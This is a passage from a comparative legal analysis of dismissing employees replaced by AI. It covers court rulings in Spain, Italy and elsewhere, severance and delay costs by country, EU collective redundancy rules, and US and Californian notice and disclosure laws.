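The first of the recent cases concerned a translation company whose customers had begun to use AI themselves. L&E Global's *Spain* (2026) reports that in May 2024 the company dismissed an employee who had worked there since 2007. Its sales had been falling for some time, and it had lost money in 2023 and early 2024. The employee argued that the official accounts showed a profit, but the High Court of Castile and León refused to reopen that question and upheld the dismissal in September 2025.

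This company had lost its work whether or not it used AI, so the case is of little help to the hypothetical employer. The company is closer to the transcription agency that could pass the Guangzhou judge's test.

The second case is a much better match. GHI Hornos Industriales, which makes industrial furnaces in the Basque Country, dismissed a draughtsman on 31 October 2025. In its dismissal letter, the company compared his salary of €29,871 a year with €4,725 for three design software licences, and said the software did the same work in less than half the time. In July 2026, the Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao ruled the dismissal unfair (*Sentencia 252/2026*).

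The court didn't object to replacing a draughtsman with software, but it found that GHI hadn't yet done so. One employee had been trained in the new tool but had never worked with it, and the head of mechanical engineering said that the company had tested the tool and then used AI instead. The company's report on that AI process dated from June 2026, more than seven months after the dismissal. Worse, an internal document from August 2025 gave the workers' characteristics and attitudes as the company's reason for not wanting to keep them. GHI also claimed that orders had fallen, but its only proof was its own reports and a spreadsheet it had made itself.

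Losing the case cost GHI only €5,877.71. The court set compensation at €12,330.56, from which GHI could deduct the severance it had already paid. If the savings claimed in its letter had been real, it would have recovered the remainder in under three months. In Spain the employer normally chooses between reinstating the worker and paying compensation, and reinstatement would have cost GHI about €20,000 in back pay alone. On the day of the dismissal, GHI had offered the draughtsman €4,194 to settle, so he gained about €1,700 more by going to court, before any legal fees. The judgment can be appealed.

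The statute sets severance for a lawful dismissal at 20 days' pay per year of service, up to 12 months' pay. For an unfair dismissal, it is 33 days' pay per year, up to 24 months' pay, for workers hired since 2012. Beltran de Heredia Ruiz cites Supreme Court rulings of December 2024 and July 2025 that bar courts from adding to the fixed sum for ordinary unfair dismissals.

### Germany looks at the job, not the business decision

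A German employer needs "urgent operational requirements" that prevent it from keeping the worker. In reviewing the decision to reorganise, labour courts check only whether it is manifestly irrational or arbitrary, and wanting to save a salary is neither. "Urgent" means that the employer can't carry out the decision by milder means than dismissal, so the translator's employer doesn't have to show that it needs the money.

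The employer has to show that the job has gone. If a company replaces a translator with a language model, the court will want to know how much work the translator did, how much of it the model now does and who does the rest. If a colleague who already works a full week has to spend an extra hour a day checking the output, the company still has work that nobody has time for. The closer the "business decision" comes to a bare decision to dismiss someone, the more detail the employer has to give. The employer may give notice before the AI system is fully running, but only if it has already taken concrete steps and can predict that the work will have disappeared by the end of the notice period.

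The employer must also offer the translator any vacant post in the company that they could do, if necessary after reasonable retraining. If it has several translators, it must compare them by length of service, age, dependants and severe disability, and dismiss the one with the weakest social claim. This is often a recent recruit rather than an experienced translator, even though the recruit may be better at working with AI. The employer can exempt someone whose skills it particularly needs, but it has to justify the exemption.

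As in Japan, an unlawful dismissal leaves the contract in force, so the employer owes back pay, less what the worker earned elsewhere. Either side can ask the court to end the contract in exchange for a payment if working together has become unreasonable, but an employer needs good reasons. The payment is normally at most 12 months' pay, rising to 15 or 18 for older workers with long service. Employers therefore face a real risk of having to take the worker back, although most disputes end in a settlement, with negotiations often starting from about five months' pay for someone like the translator. The Act covers workers after six months' employment in establishments with more than ten employees.

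As of late 2026, no German court seems to have ruled on dismissing a worker because of AI. The rules on reorganisation are old and settled, so a court would probably apply them to a language model much as it would to other software.

### Italy and the graphic designer in Rome

Since 1966, Italian law has permitted dismissal for reasons connected with production, the organisation of work and its regular functioning. In December 2016 the Court of Cassation held that an employer need not be in difficulty and may abolish a post just to become more efficient or profitable. If the employer cites a crisis, however, the crisis must be real. Pillera, in *Licenziamento legittimo se la riorganizzazione è documentata*, reports a similar ruling from Potenza in June 2025 that courts cannot review business choices if objective data and lawful selection criteria support them. These rulings give profitable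 employers more room to dismiss workers than the OECD's description of Italian law suggests.

The best-known Italian AI case involved an unprofitable company. A cybersecurity firm in Rome dismissed a graphic designer in May 2023, after she had worked there for just over a year. The firm had lost its investors' support, had cut many other jobs and was facing eviction for unpaid rent. The marketing manager took over her work using AI tools, which he told the court were good, cheap and fast. The Tribunale di Roma (2025) upheld the dismissal.

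The press called this the first dismissal caused by AI, a description that the legal journal Giustizia Insieme treats with some irony. The firm had decided to concentrate on its software, one product line no longer received new graphics, and AI helped with the design work that remained. Consulenti del Lavoro di Milano's *Quando l'intelligenza artificiale entra nel licenziamento* (2026) also describes a reorganisation caused by an economic crisis, in which AI helped a manager absorb some of the tasks. Bellini and Nigro's *Ammesso l'impiego di sistemi di IA nella riorganizzazione aziendale* (2026) stresses the court's finding that the reorganisation was genuine. The ruling shows that using AI doesn't make a genuine reorganisation unlawful. It leaves open whether AI would have been a sufficient reason without the crisis, though the 2016 ruling suggests that it could be.

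The employer also had to prove that it had no other job for the designer. The judge said a company can do this by showing that its other posts were all filled at the time of the dismissal and that it hired nobody for a reasonable period afterwards. In Rome the remaining jobs were for software developers and intelligence analysts, and the designer had no experience in either field. As a side effect, this rule gives a company planning to replace staff with AI a reason to stop recruiting for a while.

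Presutto (2026), in *Licenziamento e automazione intelligente*, accepts that the court applied settled principles but thinks the redeployment duty is too weak for AI, and proposes a duty to retrain. The concern is reasonable, because if AI removes design jobs and creates openings only for engineers, a duty to look for suitable vacancies will rarely save a designer from dismissal. But a duty to retrain would need a limit, because few designers can become software developers in a few months, and a company facing eviction can hardly pay for several years of training. France and Germany both require training, and the Rome designer would probably have lost in either country too.

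For workers hired in Italy since March 2015, compensation is between 6 and 36 months' pay. The court can order reinstatement, with up to 12 months of back pay, if the employer's stated reason was untrue. If the reason was genuine but the employer failed to look for another post for the worker, the worker receives only compensation. Simoncini (2025), in *Licenziamento per giustificato motivo oggettivo e obbligo di repêchage*, traces this distinction to two Constitutional Court rulings of 2024. Workers hired earlier may get their jobs back in either case. In firms with up to 15 employees, compensation was capped at six months' pay until the Constitutional Court struck down the cap in June 2025 (*Lavoro e previdenza oggi*, 2025).

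These remedies favour employers that give their real reason for a dismissal. A profitable Italian company that dismisses a translator because AI is cheaper, and says so, risks having to pay compensation if it overlooks a vacancy the translator could fill. If it invents a crisis instead, it may have to reinstate the translator. The Rome designer, however, found a permanent job during the case and dropped her request for reinstatement.

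### The United Kingdom's two-stage test

The first question under British law is whether there is a redundancy, which exists if the business's need "for employees to carry out work of a particular kind" has ceased or diminished, or if the employer expects it to. Because the test concerns the need for employees, it can be met even if the amount of translation stays the same or grows. The hypothetical company clearly meets it, and its profits are irrelevant.

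The second question is whether the employer acted reasonably in treating the redundancy as a sufficient reason to dismiss the translator. Tribunals consider whether the employer warned and consulted the translator, chose fairly between people doing similar work and looked for another job for the translator. They don't consider whether buying the AI system was wise. An employer that announces the dismissal on the day the software arrives will probably lose, even if nobody disputes that the software can do the work.

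An employer that loses may still pay very little. A tribunal reduces compensation to reflect the chance that a fair procedure would have ended in dismissal anyway. If proper consultation would have taken a month and changed nothing, the translator may receive only about a month's pay on top of the redundancy payment. A worker who could have moved to a vacant post could receive much more.

The translator's statutory redundancy payment is ten weeks' pay, with weekly pay capped at £751. Compensation for lost earnings is capped at a year's pay or £123,543, whichever is lower. The law that shortens the qualifying period for unfair dismissal to six months also abolishes this cap, and both changes are due to take effect in January 2027. Removing the cap matters most for highly paid or older workers who struggle to find comparable work. A tribunal can order reinstatement but hardly ever does, and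 an employer that refuses to comply pays an additional award instead.

British tribunals don't seem to have published a decision on replacing an employee with AI either. The statutory wording fits such a case so well that claimants would probably contest the procedure or the choice of employee rather than the reason for dismissal.

### What decided the AI cases

All five countries accept in principle that software can make a post redundant. All except Spain also expect an employer who makes a single worker redundant to look for another job for them. The cases were still decided mostly on whether the employer had a valid reason for the dismissal, rather than on redeployment or how the employer chose whom to dismiss.

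| Case | Was the employer in difficulty? | Outcome | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Palmas, 2019 | No | Unfair | Saving money by automation wasn't a valid reason |
| Valladolid (Castile and León), 2025 | Yes | Fair | Customers had switched to AI |
| Rome, 2025 | Yes | Fair | The crisis was real and no suitable post was free |
| Bilbao, 2026 | Claimed, not proved | Unfair | The employer wasn't yet using the software enough |

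Both employers that won were losing money, while the one employer without previous problems lost, in a first-instance judgment that other Spanish courts haven't followed. The rule that a profitable company may replace someone with AI therefore rests on statutes and on rulings about other kinds of reorganisation. These are clear enough in Germany and the United Kingdom, and fairly clear in France and Italy. Spain is the least certain of the five, because an employer there has to present a saving as a matter of competitiveness, and the judge may not agree.

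The Bilbao case matters more for companies' plans than the Las Palmas case. A cautious employer will run the AI system alongside the worker, record what it can do and dismiss the worker only once the results are good. If the trial takes six months, the rule delays replacement by about six months, whatever the severance pay. The rule also blocks dismissals based on a sales presentation, which protects workers whose jobs AI can't yet do. British law is less strict on this point because an expected fall in the need for employees is enough.

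### What the translator's dismissal would cost

The table below applies each country's rules to the translator, who has ten years of service. The figures for an unlawful dismissal are the highest ordinary award and include any severance pay. The last two columns use these sums in the earlier example, in which AI costs fall 30% a year. The table excludes notice pay and legal fees.

| Country | Lawful (months' pay) | Unlawful, maximum (months' pay) | Delay if lawful (months) | Delay at the maximum (months) | Can the worker get the job back? |
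|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2.5 | 12.5 | 1 | 6 | Only if both sides agree |
| Spain | 6.6 | 10.8 | 3 | 5 | Employer normally chooses |
| Germany | 0 (often 5 in a settlement) | 12, if a court ends the contract | 0 (2 with a settlement) | 5 | Yes, but most settle |
| Italy | 0 | 36 | 0 | 20 | Yes, if the reason was untrue |
| United Kingdom | up to 2.3 | up to 14.3 | 1 | 7 | Very rarely |

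In Germany, a dismissed worker who insists on returning can cost the employer far more than the maximum of 12 months' pay. Italy has the widest range of compensation, and its courts decide where in that range a case falls.

If a Spanish court rejects automation as a valid reason, the company owes this worker only about four months' extra pay. If every Spanish court adopted the Las Palmas reasoning, the company would delay dismissing the translator by about two months. China's doubled severance comes to 20 months' pay after ten years, nearly twice Spain's total for unfair dismissal. The Chinese courts' refusal to accept AI as a reason therefore costs an employer more than the same refusal would in Spain.

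In all five countries, even the maximum award in the table is below Coatanlem and Coste's average cost per job in a large restructuring. This is partly because a single translator has little bargaining power once that maximum is known.

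## How EU collective redundancy rules add time and bargaining

An employer that replaces one translator deals mainly with national dismissal law, but one that replaces a whole customer-service team must also complete an EU procedure before giving anyone notice. *Council Directive 98/59/EC* (Council of the European Union, 1998), which consolidated a 1975 directive, sets out this procedure. The procedure delays the dismissals and gives workers' representatives an opportunity to bargain, but it doesn't let anyone reject the employer's reason for them.

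### The steps of Directive 98/59/EC

The directive covers dismissals for reasons unrelated to the individual worker once they reach a threshold. Each country chooses between two thresholds. One is 20 dismissals within 90 days, whatever the size of the workplace. The other counts dismissals within 30 days and depends on workplace size: 10 dismissals in workplaces with 21 to 99 workers, 10% of the workforce in those with 100 to 299, and 30 dismissals in larger ones.

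If there are at least five redundancies, other terminations on the employer's initiative also count toward the threshold. An employer with 500 staff therefore can't avoid the procedure by dismissing 15 people and paying another 15 to leave in the same month. Ordinary resignations and the expiry of fixed-term contracts don't count.

An employer contemplating collective redundancies must consult workers' representatives "in good time with a view to reaching an agreement". The talks must cover ways to avoid or reduce the dismissals and to soften their consequences, for example through retraining. The employer must state in writing why it plans the dismissals, over what period they will take place, and how many workers in each category it employs and plans to dismiss. It must also explain how it will select the workers to be dismissed and calculate any extra redundancy pay. Countries may let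 the representatives call in experts, which could help when the two sides disagree about what an AI system can do.

The employer must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals can't take effect until 30 days later. The authority is supposed to use this time to look for solutions. Countries may let it shorten the wait or extend it to 60 days or more. The wait runs alongside workers' notice periods, so it makes no difference to someone entitled to three months' notice.

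The directive does not require anyone to judge the employer's reason. A profitable company that finds AI cheaper has the same duties as a company close to bankruptcy. In 2024 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, applied the directive to a Spanish employer whose retirement ended 54 people's jobs, as Agence Europe's *Collective redundancies directive also applies when employers retire, according to CJEU* reports. The reasons an employer gives in writing can still matter later under national law. A company that told its works council that AI would answer billing queries will find it hard to persuade a judge that it dismissed the staff because sales had fallen.

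### When consultation must start and finish

German employers used to give notice first and complete the collective redundancy procedure during the notice period. In the Junk case of 2005, the Court of Justice ruled that the relevant date is when the employer gives notice, not when the job ends, as the German law firm FGvW explains. An employer must therefore finish consulting and notify the authority before it gives notice. This ruling probably adds more time than the 30-day wait, because the notice period can now start only after consultation ends.

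The Akavan case of 2009 concerned when consultation must begin. Fujitsu Siemens had closed a computer plant in Finland, and the unions argued that the parent company had decided on the closure before anyone consulted them. The Court held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate or plan collective redundancies, even if it can't yet supply all the required information. In a group of companies, the duty begins only after the parent has identified which subsidiary the cuts will affect. The Court also warned that consulting too early could worry workers needlessly and restrict a company's flexibility.

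In 2024, in a case about a hotel company in Mallorca, the Court added that employers must start consultations once the planned job cuts could exceed the threshold, even if it isn't certain that they will. The Belgian employment lawyer De Koster asks in *When to start consultations on a prospective and potential collective lay-off* whether this standard is too demanding.

These rulings leave it uncertain when a firm adopting AI has to start consulting workers' representatives. Testing whether a chatbot can answer customers' questions probably doesn't trigger the duty, since the firm may end up cutting no jobs, but signing a three-year contract for a system whose business case assumes 120 fewer employees probably does. Between those two stages, a firm has a reason to keep estimates of job losses out of its planning documents, though judges may not believe that it made none.

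The Court has also limited states' power to block redundancies. Greek law once let the labour minister refuse collective dismissals based on labour market conditions, the company's situation or the interests of the national economy. The cement maker AGET Iraklis challenged a refusal that kept it from closing a plant with more than 200 workers. In 2016 the Court held that the directive doesn't prohibit such a veto in principle, but that the Greek criteria were too vague and restricted companies' freedom of establishment too much. High unemployment didn't justify them. A government that wanted to block AI layoffs would therefore need precise criteria that courts could review, and protecting the national economy wouldn't be a sufficient aim.

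### Mistakes in the notification

The directive leaves penalties to national law, and Germany's is one of the harshest. If an employer gets the procedure wrong, the dismissals can be invalid, so the contracts continue and wages accrue until the employer repeats the procedure and gives notice again.

One of the two senates of Germany's Federal Labour Court that handle these disputes wanted to soften this rule. It argued that a failure to inform an authority shouldn't decide whether an individual's contract has ended, and that invalidating the dismissal was out of proportion to the mistake. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed in two judgments on 30 October 2025. Under one of them, *Case C-134/24, Tomann*, an employer that dismissed someone without notifying the authority can't repair the mistake by notifying it afterwards and waiting 30 days.

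The other judgment, the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fifth Chamber) of 30 October 2025* in the Sewel case, concerned an airline with about 348 employees. When the airline became insolvent in 2020, its administrator told the authority only that consultation with the pilots' representatives had begun and would continue. According to Buse's *No relief for collective redundancies*, the Court held that the authority's lack of objection does not make such a notification adequate, and that delaying the dismissals until the employer has notified properly is not a sufficient penalty.

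The Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) applied both judgments on 1 April 2026. In *6 AZR 157/22*, it held the dismissal invalid because the employer had not notified the authority. In *6 AZR 152/22*, which concerned the airline, it held the dismissal invalid because the employer had notified the authority before finishing consultation. The captain who brought the airline case had received notice in July 2020. Unless the administrator gave her notice again in the meantime, her contract had continued for more than five years after it was supposed to end.

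Smaller mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. On 25 June 2026 the same court upheld a notification that slightly overstated the number of dismissals. The law firm Heuking (2026) welcomes the ruling for the clarity it brings. The National Law Review's *Minor Errors in German Mass Layoff Notices Do Not Automatically Invalidate Terminations* (2026) explains that the court looked at the notification's purpose. An employer can also defend a dismissal if its only error was not sending the authority an early copy of what it told the works council. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that this duty doesn't protect individual workers, according to Agence Europe's *Obligation to provide prior information on proposed collective redundancies*.

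### What Germany, France and the United Kingdom add

In Germany, the employer and the works council negotiate over two documents. The first, a reconciliation of interests, sets out whether, when and how the employer will make the cuts. The employer only has to make a serious attempt to agree on it and can go ahead if the talks fail, so the works council can't save the jobs by refusing to sign. The second, a social plan, compensates workers, usually with severance pay and sometimes with a period in a transfer company, which employs and trains them while they look for work. If they can't agree on a social plan, a conciliation board with a neutral chair can impose one, taking into account what the company can afford. This means the works council can usually secure money for the people who lose their jobs.

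A company with 800 employees must provide a social plan if it dismisses at least 10% of them. The threshold is lower if the cuts are part of a wider change, such as the introduction of fundamentally new working methods. A works council could argue that replacing a department with AI is such a change, and so demand a plan for 50 dismissals.

French employers with at least 50 staff need a job protection plan if they dismiss ten or more people within 30 days. The plan sets out redeployment, training and other help. The employer can agree on it with unions that represent a majority of staff or write it alone, and the regional labour administration must then approve it. Officials check the procedure and whether the measures are adequate given the company's means. They don't assess the economic reason for the dismissals, which workers can contest separately in court. Without approval, the dismissals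 are void. The law limits how long talks can delay the employer by capping consultation at three months for 100 to 249 dismissals.

The United Kingdom kept its version of the directive after leaving the EU. According to Chambers and Partners' *Employment Rights Bill*, employers must notify the government, inform employee representatives and start consulting at least 30 days before the first dismissal takes effect. The minimum is 45 days for 100 or more dismissals at one establishment. If an employer skips these steps, the dismissals remain valid under British law, but a tribunal can make a protective award to each affected worker. The law firm Littler notes that the maximum award doubled to 180 days' gross pay on 6 April 2026.

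Some British employers used to pay the award rather than consult. Paz, in *The UK government consults on new collective consultation obligations*, expects more of them to consult now instead of "buying out" the duty. The arithmetic supports this. If AI saves 60% of a worker's pay, skipping a 45-day consultation saves the employer 27 days' pay. Under the old maximum award of 90 days' pay, skipping was worthwhile if the employer expected to pay less than 30% of the maximum on average, perhaps because many workers wouldn't claim. Now that the maximum has doubled, the threshold is 15%.

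### Consultation on the AI system itself

A works council may be able to delay an AI system before the employer has proposed any dismissals. French employers with at least 50 staff must consult their works council when they introduce new technology. The council has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer has to wait, but the council can't veto the system.

In February 2025 a court in Nanterre, near Paris, ordered a company to suspend several AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council. The company said it was only running a pilot, but employees were already using the tools, so the judge treated the pilot as the start of deployment. A court in Créteil also sided with a works council that July. In February 2026 a Paris court allowed Microsoft's Copilot without consultation, which shows that judges don't treat every AI tool as an important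 enough change to require it. A general assistant that helps staff write emails is easier to introduce without consultation than a system that takes over customer calls.

German works councils have a stronger right, though over a narrower subject. An employer needs their consent, or a decision by a conciliation board, before it introduces technology capable of monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Customer-service software usually records who handled which query and how long it took, so it usually falls under this rule. The council can't legally refuse consent just because the system will replace people, but in practice it can offer quick agreement on monitoring in return for a promise of no dismissals for two years. In January 2024, however, a labour court in Hamburg rejected a works council's attempt to stop employees from using ChatGPT through their private accounts, because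 the employer couldn't see the data.

EU law requires less. *Towards a quality jobs act* (Pape, 2026) explains that under the AI Act, employers must inform workers before using a high-risk AI system and ensure human oversight. The employment systems that the Act treats as high-risk mostly recruit, assess or manage workers. A chatbot that answers customers' questions would normally not count as high-risk, even if it replaced the entire customer service department.

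Revised rules will also require large multinationals to consult their European Works Councils, which represent staff across borders, before taking a decision. Countries must apply the rules by 1 January 2028 and consider company turnover when setting fines, according to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*.

Workers' influence through consultation depends on its timing. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that workers who hear about a system shortly before installation have no real influence, and they want collective bargaining over the system's design. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms in which consulting workers improved job quality without losing the productivity gains. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only three firms, and job quality could improve for the workers who stay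 even if the total number of jobs falls.

### A timeline for 120 customer-service jobs

Suppose a company has 800 employees at one site, 400 of them in customer service, and wants to replace 120 of the customer service workers with AI. As in the earlier example, each worker costs 5,000 a month. The AI system is ready to use and costs 2,000 a month per job, so the company would save 360,000 a month, or about 83,000 a week. The workers have eight years of service on average.

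The table shows how long each step takes and what it costs in lost savings. In the French case, an expert examines the AI system, each consultation runs to its statutory limit, and the company reaches an agreement with its unions. The British consultation period is the statutory minimum. German law sets no length for either negotiation, so the 12 and 16 weeks are assumptions.

| Step | Germany | France | United Kingdom |
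|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation on the AI system | 12 weeks, 1.0 million | 9 weeks, 0.7 million | No general duty |
| Consultation on the job cuts | 16 weeks, 1.3 million | 13 weeks, 1.1 million | 6 weeks, 0.5 million |
| Notification or approval | 1 week, 0.1 million | 2 weeks, 0.2 million | At the same time |
| Workers' notice periods | 13 weeks, 1.1 million | 9 weeks, 0.7 million | 8 weeks, 0.7 million |
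| Severance or redundancy pay | 2.4 million | 1.2 million | 0.7 million |
| Total | 42 weeks, 5.9 million | 33 weeks, 3.9 million | 14 weeks, 1.9 million |

The German severance figure assumes a social plan worth half a month's pay per year of service. The French and British figures are statutory minimums, and the French one excludes anything the job protection plan adds. The 30-day wait doesn't appear because it runs during the notice period or, in Britain, overlaps with consultation.

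In total, the cuts cost about 10 months' pay per job in Germany, 7 in France and 3 in the United Kingdom. Payments to workers account for only 4, 2 and just over 1 of those months. Coatanlem and Coste's averages for large restructurings are far higher, at 31, 38 and 18 months, and bargaining probably accounts for much of the difference.

If a German works council can prolong the negotiations by ten weeks, the company loses about 830,000 in savings, or 1.4 months' pay per job. It should therefore be willing to add up to that much to the social plan in return for an early agreement. If the AI system cost only 500 a month per job, the same delay would lose the company about two months' pay per job. Cheaper AI therefore makes firms more eager to cut jobs, but it also lets the works council ask for more, whereas severance set by a fixed formula wouldn't rise.

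A company can save time by consulting on the AI system while engineers are still building it. In the German example this would shorten the process from 42 weeks to 30. But the Nanterre order shows that the company can't let employees start using the system before consultation ends and call it a test.

Rushing the notification would be a bad idea in Germany. If a court declared all 120 dismissals invalid 18 months after the contracts should have ended, the company would owe up to 10.8 million in back pay, less what the workers had earned elsewhere. Many workers would lose this claim because they must sue within three weeks of receiving notice. But even if only half sued, the company could owe 5.4 million, compared with the roughly 3.5 million that all the delays in the table cost it.

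### Replacing people in small batches

A company can avoid the directive by dismissing people gradually. At a site with 800 employees, in a country that counts dismissals over 30 days, it could dismiss 29 people every 31 days. The last of the 120 workers would get notice after about 18 weeks, compared with 29 weeks in the German timeline. In a country where the threshold is 20 dismissals over 90 days, batches of 19 would take about 18 months.

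Companies can't avoid the collective rules just by splitting dismissals across calendar months. The Court of Justice ruled in 2020 that the threshold can be tested over any consecutive 30 or 90 days that include the dismissal being challenged, whether the other dismissals came before or after it. National rules also limit staggering. German courts treat staggered dismissals under a single plan as one change when they decide whether the works council can negotiate a social plan. In France, if an employer dismisses more than ten people within three months without reaching ten in any 30 days, further dismissals in the next three months fall under the collective rules.

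Companies can replace workers with AI more gradually than they can close a factory. A plant usually shuts on a particular date, but a company can automate password resets in March, billing queries in May and complaints in September. If it decides on each step separately, after seeing how the last one went, it may truthfully say that it never planned 120 redundancies. If managers agreed on the total at the start, they are only spreading out the dismissals, but workers may struggle to prove that there was such an agreement.

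British employers can also spread cuts across sites. A company that dismisses 15 people at each of eight call centres has no duty to consult collectively, because the duty applies only when there are at least 20 dismissals at one establishment. The government's consultation document *Make Work Pay* acknowledges that large numbers of employees miss out on collective consultation this way. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will add a threshold for the whole organisation, but the government had not yet chosen the number when it asked for views in early 2026. NHS Employers, which represents health service employers in England, doesn't expect the change to take effect before 2027.

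The company may not need to dismiss anyone. If 3% of its 400 customer-service staff resign each month and it replaces none of them, it will have 120 fewer after about a year. This takes only ten weeks longer than the German procedure and requires no social plan. In *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market*, Goodger, Valetto and Kuiper (2026) expect Europe's high level of collective bargaining to lead firms to adjust to AI mainly by hiring less. The collective redundancy rules are another reason for firms to do so.

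### The Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a law called the Quality Jobs Act, which could give workers a say earlier. It consulted unions and employers' organisations twice, and the second round ended on 28 September 2026. *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists five areas for action, including AI at work and fair digital and green transitions. Aloisi and De Stefano report that the responsible commissioner, Roxana Mînzatu, hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December. On 1 December the Commission had still not published it, and 800 workers rallied outside its headquarters to demand strict rules on subcontracting, according to EFBWW, a federation of building workers' unions.

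The part on transitions matters most for collective redundancies. Pape writes that the Commission could strengthen the early involvement of workers under several existing directives, including the one on collective redundancies. The company with 120 jobs to cut might then consult workers before it chooses an AI system instead of after. Consulting them while it compared suppliers would add little delay. The European Parliament has also asked for a right to training during working hours, which could help customer-service staff move to other posts.

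The chapter on AI may not slow replacement much, because it concerns algorithmic management, meaning software that allocates work, monitors staff or assesses them. Stricter rules could delay a customer-service system that also scores the remaining employees, but not necessarily one that only handles customer enquiries. None of the five areas concerns whether AI is a valid reason for dismissal.

It is also unclear how much of the Act will be binding. Angene (2026) notes in *The EU Quality Jobs Act* that the Commission hadn't decided between one directive and several separate laws. In a statement published by industriAll Europe, which represents industrial workers, unions complain that many of the Commission's options aren't legislation. BusinessEurope, the main employers' organisation, warns that too much regulation could harm competitiveness. Goodger and colleagues criticise the Commission's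 preparatory roadmap for concentrating on enforcing existing rules. The Parliament and national governments would still have to agree to any directive, and countries usually get about two years to put one into national law. Companies planning job cuts for 2027 will therefore almost certainly follow the 1998 rules.

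## Notice, a fixed price or state permission: the United States, the Philippines and India

Under the earlier assumptions, a German company that wanted to replace 120 of its 400 customer-service workers with AI would need about 42 weeks. In most American states it could dismiss all 120 the same day. In the Philippines it would have to give a month's notice and pay each worker a fixed amount per year of service. India requires government permission for some dismissals, but probably not for these.

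### At-will employment and the WARN Act

American employers can dismiss at-will workers without a reason, so courts don't have to decide whether replacing them with AI is a good reason. The exceptions are narrow. An employer can't use AI as a pretext for getting rid of older workers or union organisers, and union contracts often limit layoffs. Montana requires good cause for dismissal after a probationary period, but a legitimate business reason counts as good cause.

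The main federal rule on large layoffs is the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988. SHRM's *New York State Requires Employers to Disclose AI-Related Layoffs* (2025) summarises it as requiring employers with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice before laying off 50 or more people at one site. The statute also exempts layoffs of fewer than 500 people unless they affect at least a third of the site's staff or close a whole unit.

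The company with 120 jobs to cut has 800 employees at its site, so it would lay off only 15% of them and wouldn't have to give federal notice. New York's stricter law wouldn't apply either. It covers layoffs of at least 25 full-time employees who make up a third of the workforce at one location, or of 250 in total, according to SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act*.

California would require notice, because its version of the Act, Cal-WARN, covers any layoff of 50 people within 30 days at a workplace with at least 75. Waiting 60 days would cost the company about 0.7 million in lost savings, compared with a total of 5.9 million in the German timeline. It could avoid this loss by sending the notices while engineers were still finishing the AI system. The employer doesn't have to negotiate or get approval for the layoffs.

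### New York's question about automation

In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers on its layoff notice form whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that ticks the box must name the technology (National Law Review, 2026). By early 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 employees, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. None of the employers had ticked the box. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, still put the number at zero in December 2026.

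Employers have been much more open in public about AI's role in job cuts. Giella reports that the recruiting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks layoff announcements, counted 142,393 American job cuts attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts.

Some AI layoffs in New York are too small to require a notice. In July 2026, TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reported a union's complaint that a medical centre in the Bronx had replaced 12 nurses with an AI-powered system. Even if the union is right, the hospital didn't have to file a notice, because the threshold is 25 workers. But the threshold doesn't explain why none of the employers that did file a notice mentioned automation.

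### California's two laws

At the end of September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI and dismissal. Kobie (2026) reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* that one of them, the No Robo Bosses Act (SB 947), covers AI that makes personnel decisions and requires human oversight when an employer fires or disciplines someone. A manager who personally decides to replace 60 people with a chatbot can still comply with the Act.

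The other law, SB 951, applies to Cal-WARN notices when AI or other automation has caused a layoff "in whole or in substantial part". According to the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice. It must also give the number, occupation and location of the layoffs due to automation, the job functions it will automate and the type of AI system. The state will publish summaries of these notices.

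The new law gives workers no more time or money, because the thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same (Littler, *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*, 2026). The signed text doesn't set a starting date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws, although Giella gives July 2027.

Earlier drafts of the bill would have affected firms' decisions more. One version in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026) required 90 days' notice before AI displaced 25 workers or a quarter of the workforce. At employers with more than 100 workers, displaced staff would have had the first chance to bid for other positions, a right similar to the European redeployment duty. Employers would also have had to notify the state when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. Legislators dropped all three provisions. Instead, a state department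 must report on AI and hiring by January 2028, and it may recommend a notice of this kind.

A company can avoid the new disclosure by dismissing its 120 workers in three batches of 40, each 31 days apart, so that it never lays off 50 people within 30 days. This takes about nine weeks, as long as the notice period.

### Other proposals to report or restrict AI layoffs

Connecticut also passed a disclosure law in 2026, which took effect in October. According to Giella, it uses layoff notices to establish whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technological changes.

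New York's legislature has passed a much broader measure, the AI Labor Information Act. According to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), public companies and businesses with more than 50 employees would have to report every year how many people AI had displaced. They would also report new jobs, changes in working hours and positions they chose not to refill because of AI. The last figure would capture replacement by attrition, which doesn't appear in layoff notices. The bill was still waiting for the governor's signature in early September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

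In Congress, the bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI layoffs to the Department of Labor. A broader draft from June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would amend the WARN Act. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* (2026), employers would have to say when AI was a "substantial factor" in a mass layoff, estimate the percentage of job losses due to AI, and describe any steps they had taken to retrain the workers.

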